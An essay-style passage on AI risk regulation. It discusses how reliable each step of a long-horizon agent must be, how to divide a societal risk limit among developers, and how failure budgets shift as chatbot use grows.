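An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that if every step is 99 percent reliable and the steps are independent, the chance of getting them all right falls below half at 69 steps. Dividing the budget of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ equally among the steps of a 100-step task would allow each step a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

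That calculation assumes that steps are independent and that an agent can't recover from a mistake. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) says that engineers usually justify independence on the grounds that a system's memory resets between demands. An agent's memory doesn't reset between steps. In data cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a coding agent's edits had a 90.5 percent chance of eventually succeeding, but only 57.2 percent after a failed edit. Part of the gap may arise because hard tasks produce more failed edits.

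*Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that agents' success falls faster on long tasks than it would if steps failed independently, because mistakes persist. One model succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. With independent steps, it would succeed on 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it managed only 22 percent. The average over all ten models, however, fell more slowly than independence predicts. It went from 76.3 percent on short tasks to 50.5 percent on long ones, while the predicted rate was 34 percent (76.3 percent raised to the fourth power).

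Researchers also disagree about how failures are spread over time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a person would need to do it. If so, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a ten-hour task would be 99.9 percent reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ord concluded in 2026 that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the rate were constant within each task, because the tasks on which an agent goes longest without failing are mostly easy ones.

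Most of these failures are harmless, such as code that doesn't run. But a regulator can't convert between a budget per task and a budget per step without knowing how one mistake affects the next.

### Sharing the total among developers

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a numeric risk limit as a budget that a developer may divide among different capabilities, partly according to their expected benefits. A company that mainly wanted its model to write better code could allot more of its risk budget to cyberattacks. A regulator dividing a total risk limit among companies would face the same choice on a larger scale.

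The simplest way to divide a risk limit is into equal shares, as the British did when they divided the aviation limit among a hundred failure conditions. Equal shares work badly for companies of different sizes. If a developer with 900 million users and one with 100 million may each cause 50 deaths a year, the smaller developer's users can face nine times the risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which proposes allowances for computing power rather than risk, rejects equal shares because OpenAI would get no more than a much smaller company. It would instead base each company's allowance on an efficiency benchmark. The equivalent for risk would be the same allowed failure rate per use for every company.

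That would also roughly divide the limit by benefit if every use were equally valuable. But helping someone recognise a stroke is worth more than writing a birthday poem. A regulator who wanted to account for this would have to compare the two, which would give every company a reason to exaggerate its benefits.

Dividing the limit according to what each developer would spend to reduce risk can save a lot of money. Suppose two developers with equally many users each cause 80 deaths a year, and the regulator wants the total to fall from 160 to 100. Preventing a death costs the first developer $1 million and the second $4 million. With equal shares, each prevents 30 deaths, at a total cost of $150 million. If the first developer prevents all 60, the total cost is $60 million. But the second developer's users, who may not know it, then face four times the risk that the first's do.

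Tradable allowances would reach the same result without requiring the regulator to know anyone's costs. Each developer would start with an allowance of 50 deaths, and the first would sell 30 to the second for somewhere between $1 million and $4 million each. The weakness is that a developer has to estimate how many people its chatbot kills, whereas a power station can measure how much fuel it burns. A developer whose estimate was too low would sell allowances it needed, and actual deaths would exceed the limit. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a related problem within a single AI system, where unused allowance for the hardware could hide an excess in the model.

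Trading raises less of a fairness problem for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, because a person's risk doesn't depend on whose product they use. But developers are least able to estimate this kind of risk.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee that rises with their risk. To estimate that risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, and use a payment scheme meant to reward honest answers. The fee would give every developer a reason to keep reducing its risk, whereas a fixed share of the risk limit gives a developer no reason to go below its share. But a fee wouldn't limit total risk, since developers could choose to take more risk and pay more.

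### What happens as use grows

If the societal risk limit stays fixed, the failure budget per use shrinks as use grows. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT users sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. Growth of that size would cut the budget per message by a third, so a chatbot that met its budget in January could exceed it in July without any change to the model.

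A regulator could instead fix the risk to each user or the failure rate per use. For each rule, the table shows the budget per use and the permitted deaths a year, which start at 100.

| What stays fixed | Twice as many users | Twice as many uses by each user |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 100 deaths, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 deaths, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Risk to each user | 200 deaths, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 deaths, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
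| Failure rate per use | 200 deaths, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 200 deaths, 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Aviation fixes the permitted accident rate per flight hour, so the permitted number of accidents grows with air traffic. For chatbot harms that are spread across many users, fixing the permitted risk to each user seems a reasonable compromise, because it protects heavy users without penalising a developer for attracting new ones. A per-user limit makes little sense for a catastrophe that would also kill people who never use AI. The permitted total risk of such a catastrophe has to stay the same however many users there are.

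A fixed limit on total deaths can also prevent growth that would save lives. Suppose a billion new users would otherwise guess their own doses, and 200 of them a year would die as a result. If the chatbot's advice kills 100 of them a year instead, the deaths it causes double from 100 to 200 a year and exceed the limit, although 100 fewer people die overall. To allow for this, a regulator would need to know how often people without the chatbot make fatal mistakes with their medicines, much as Waymo needs the crash rate of human drivers.
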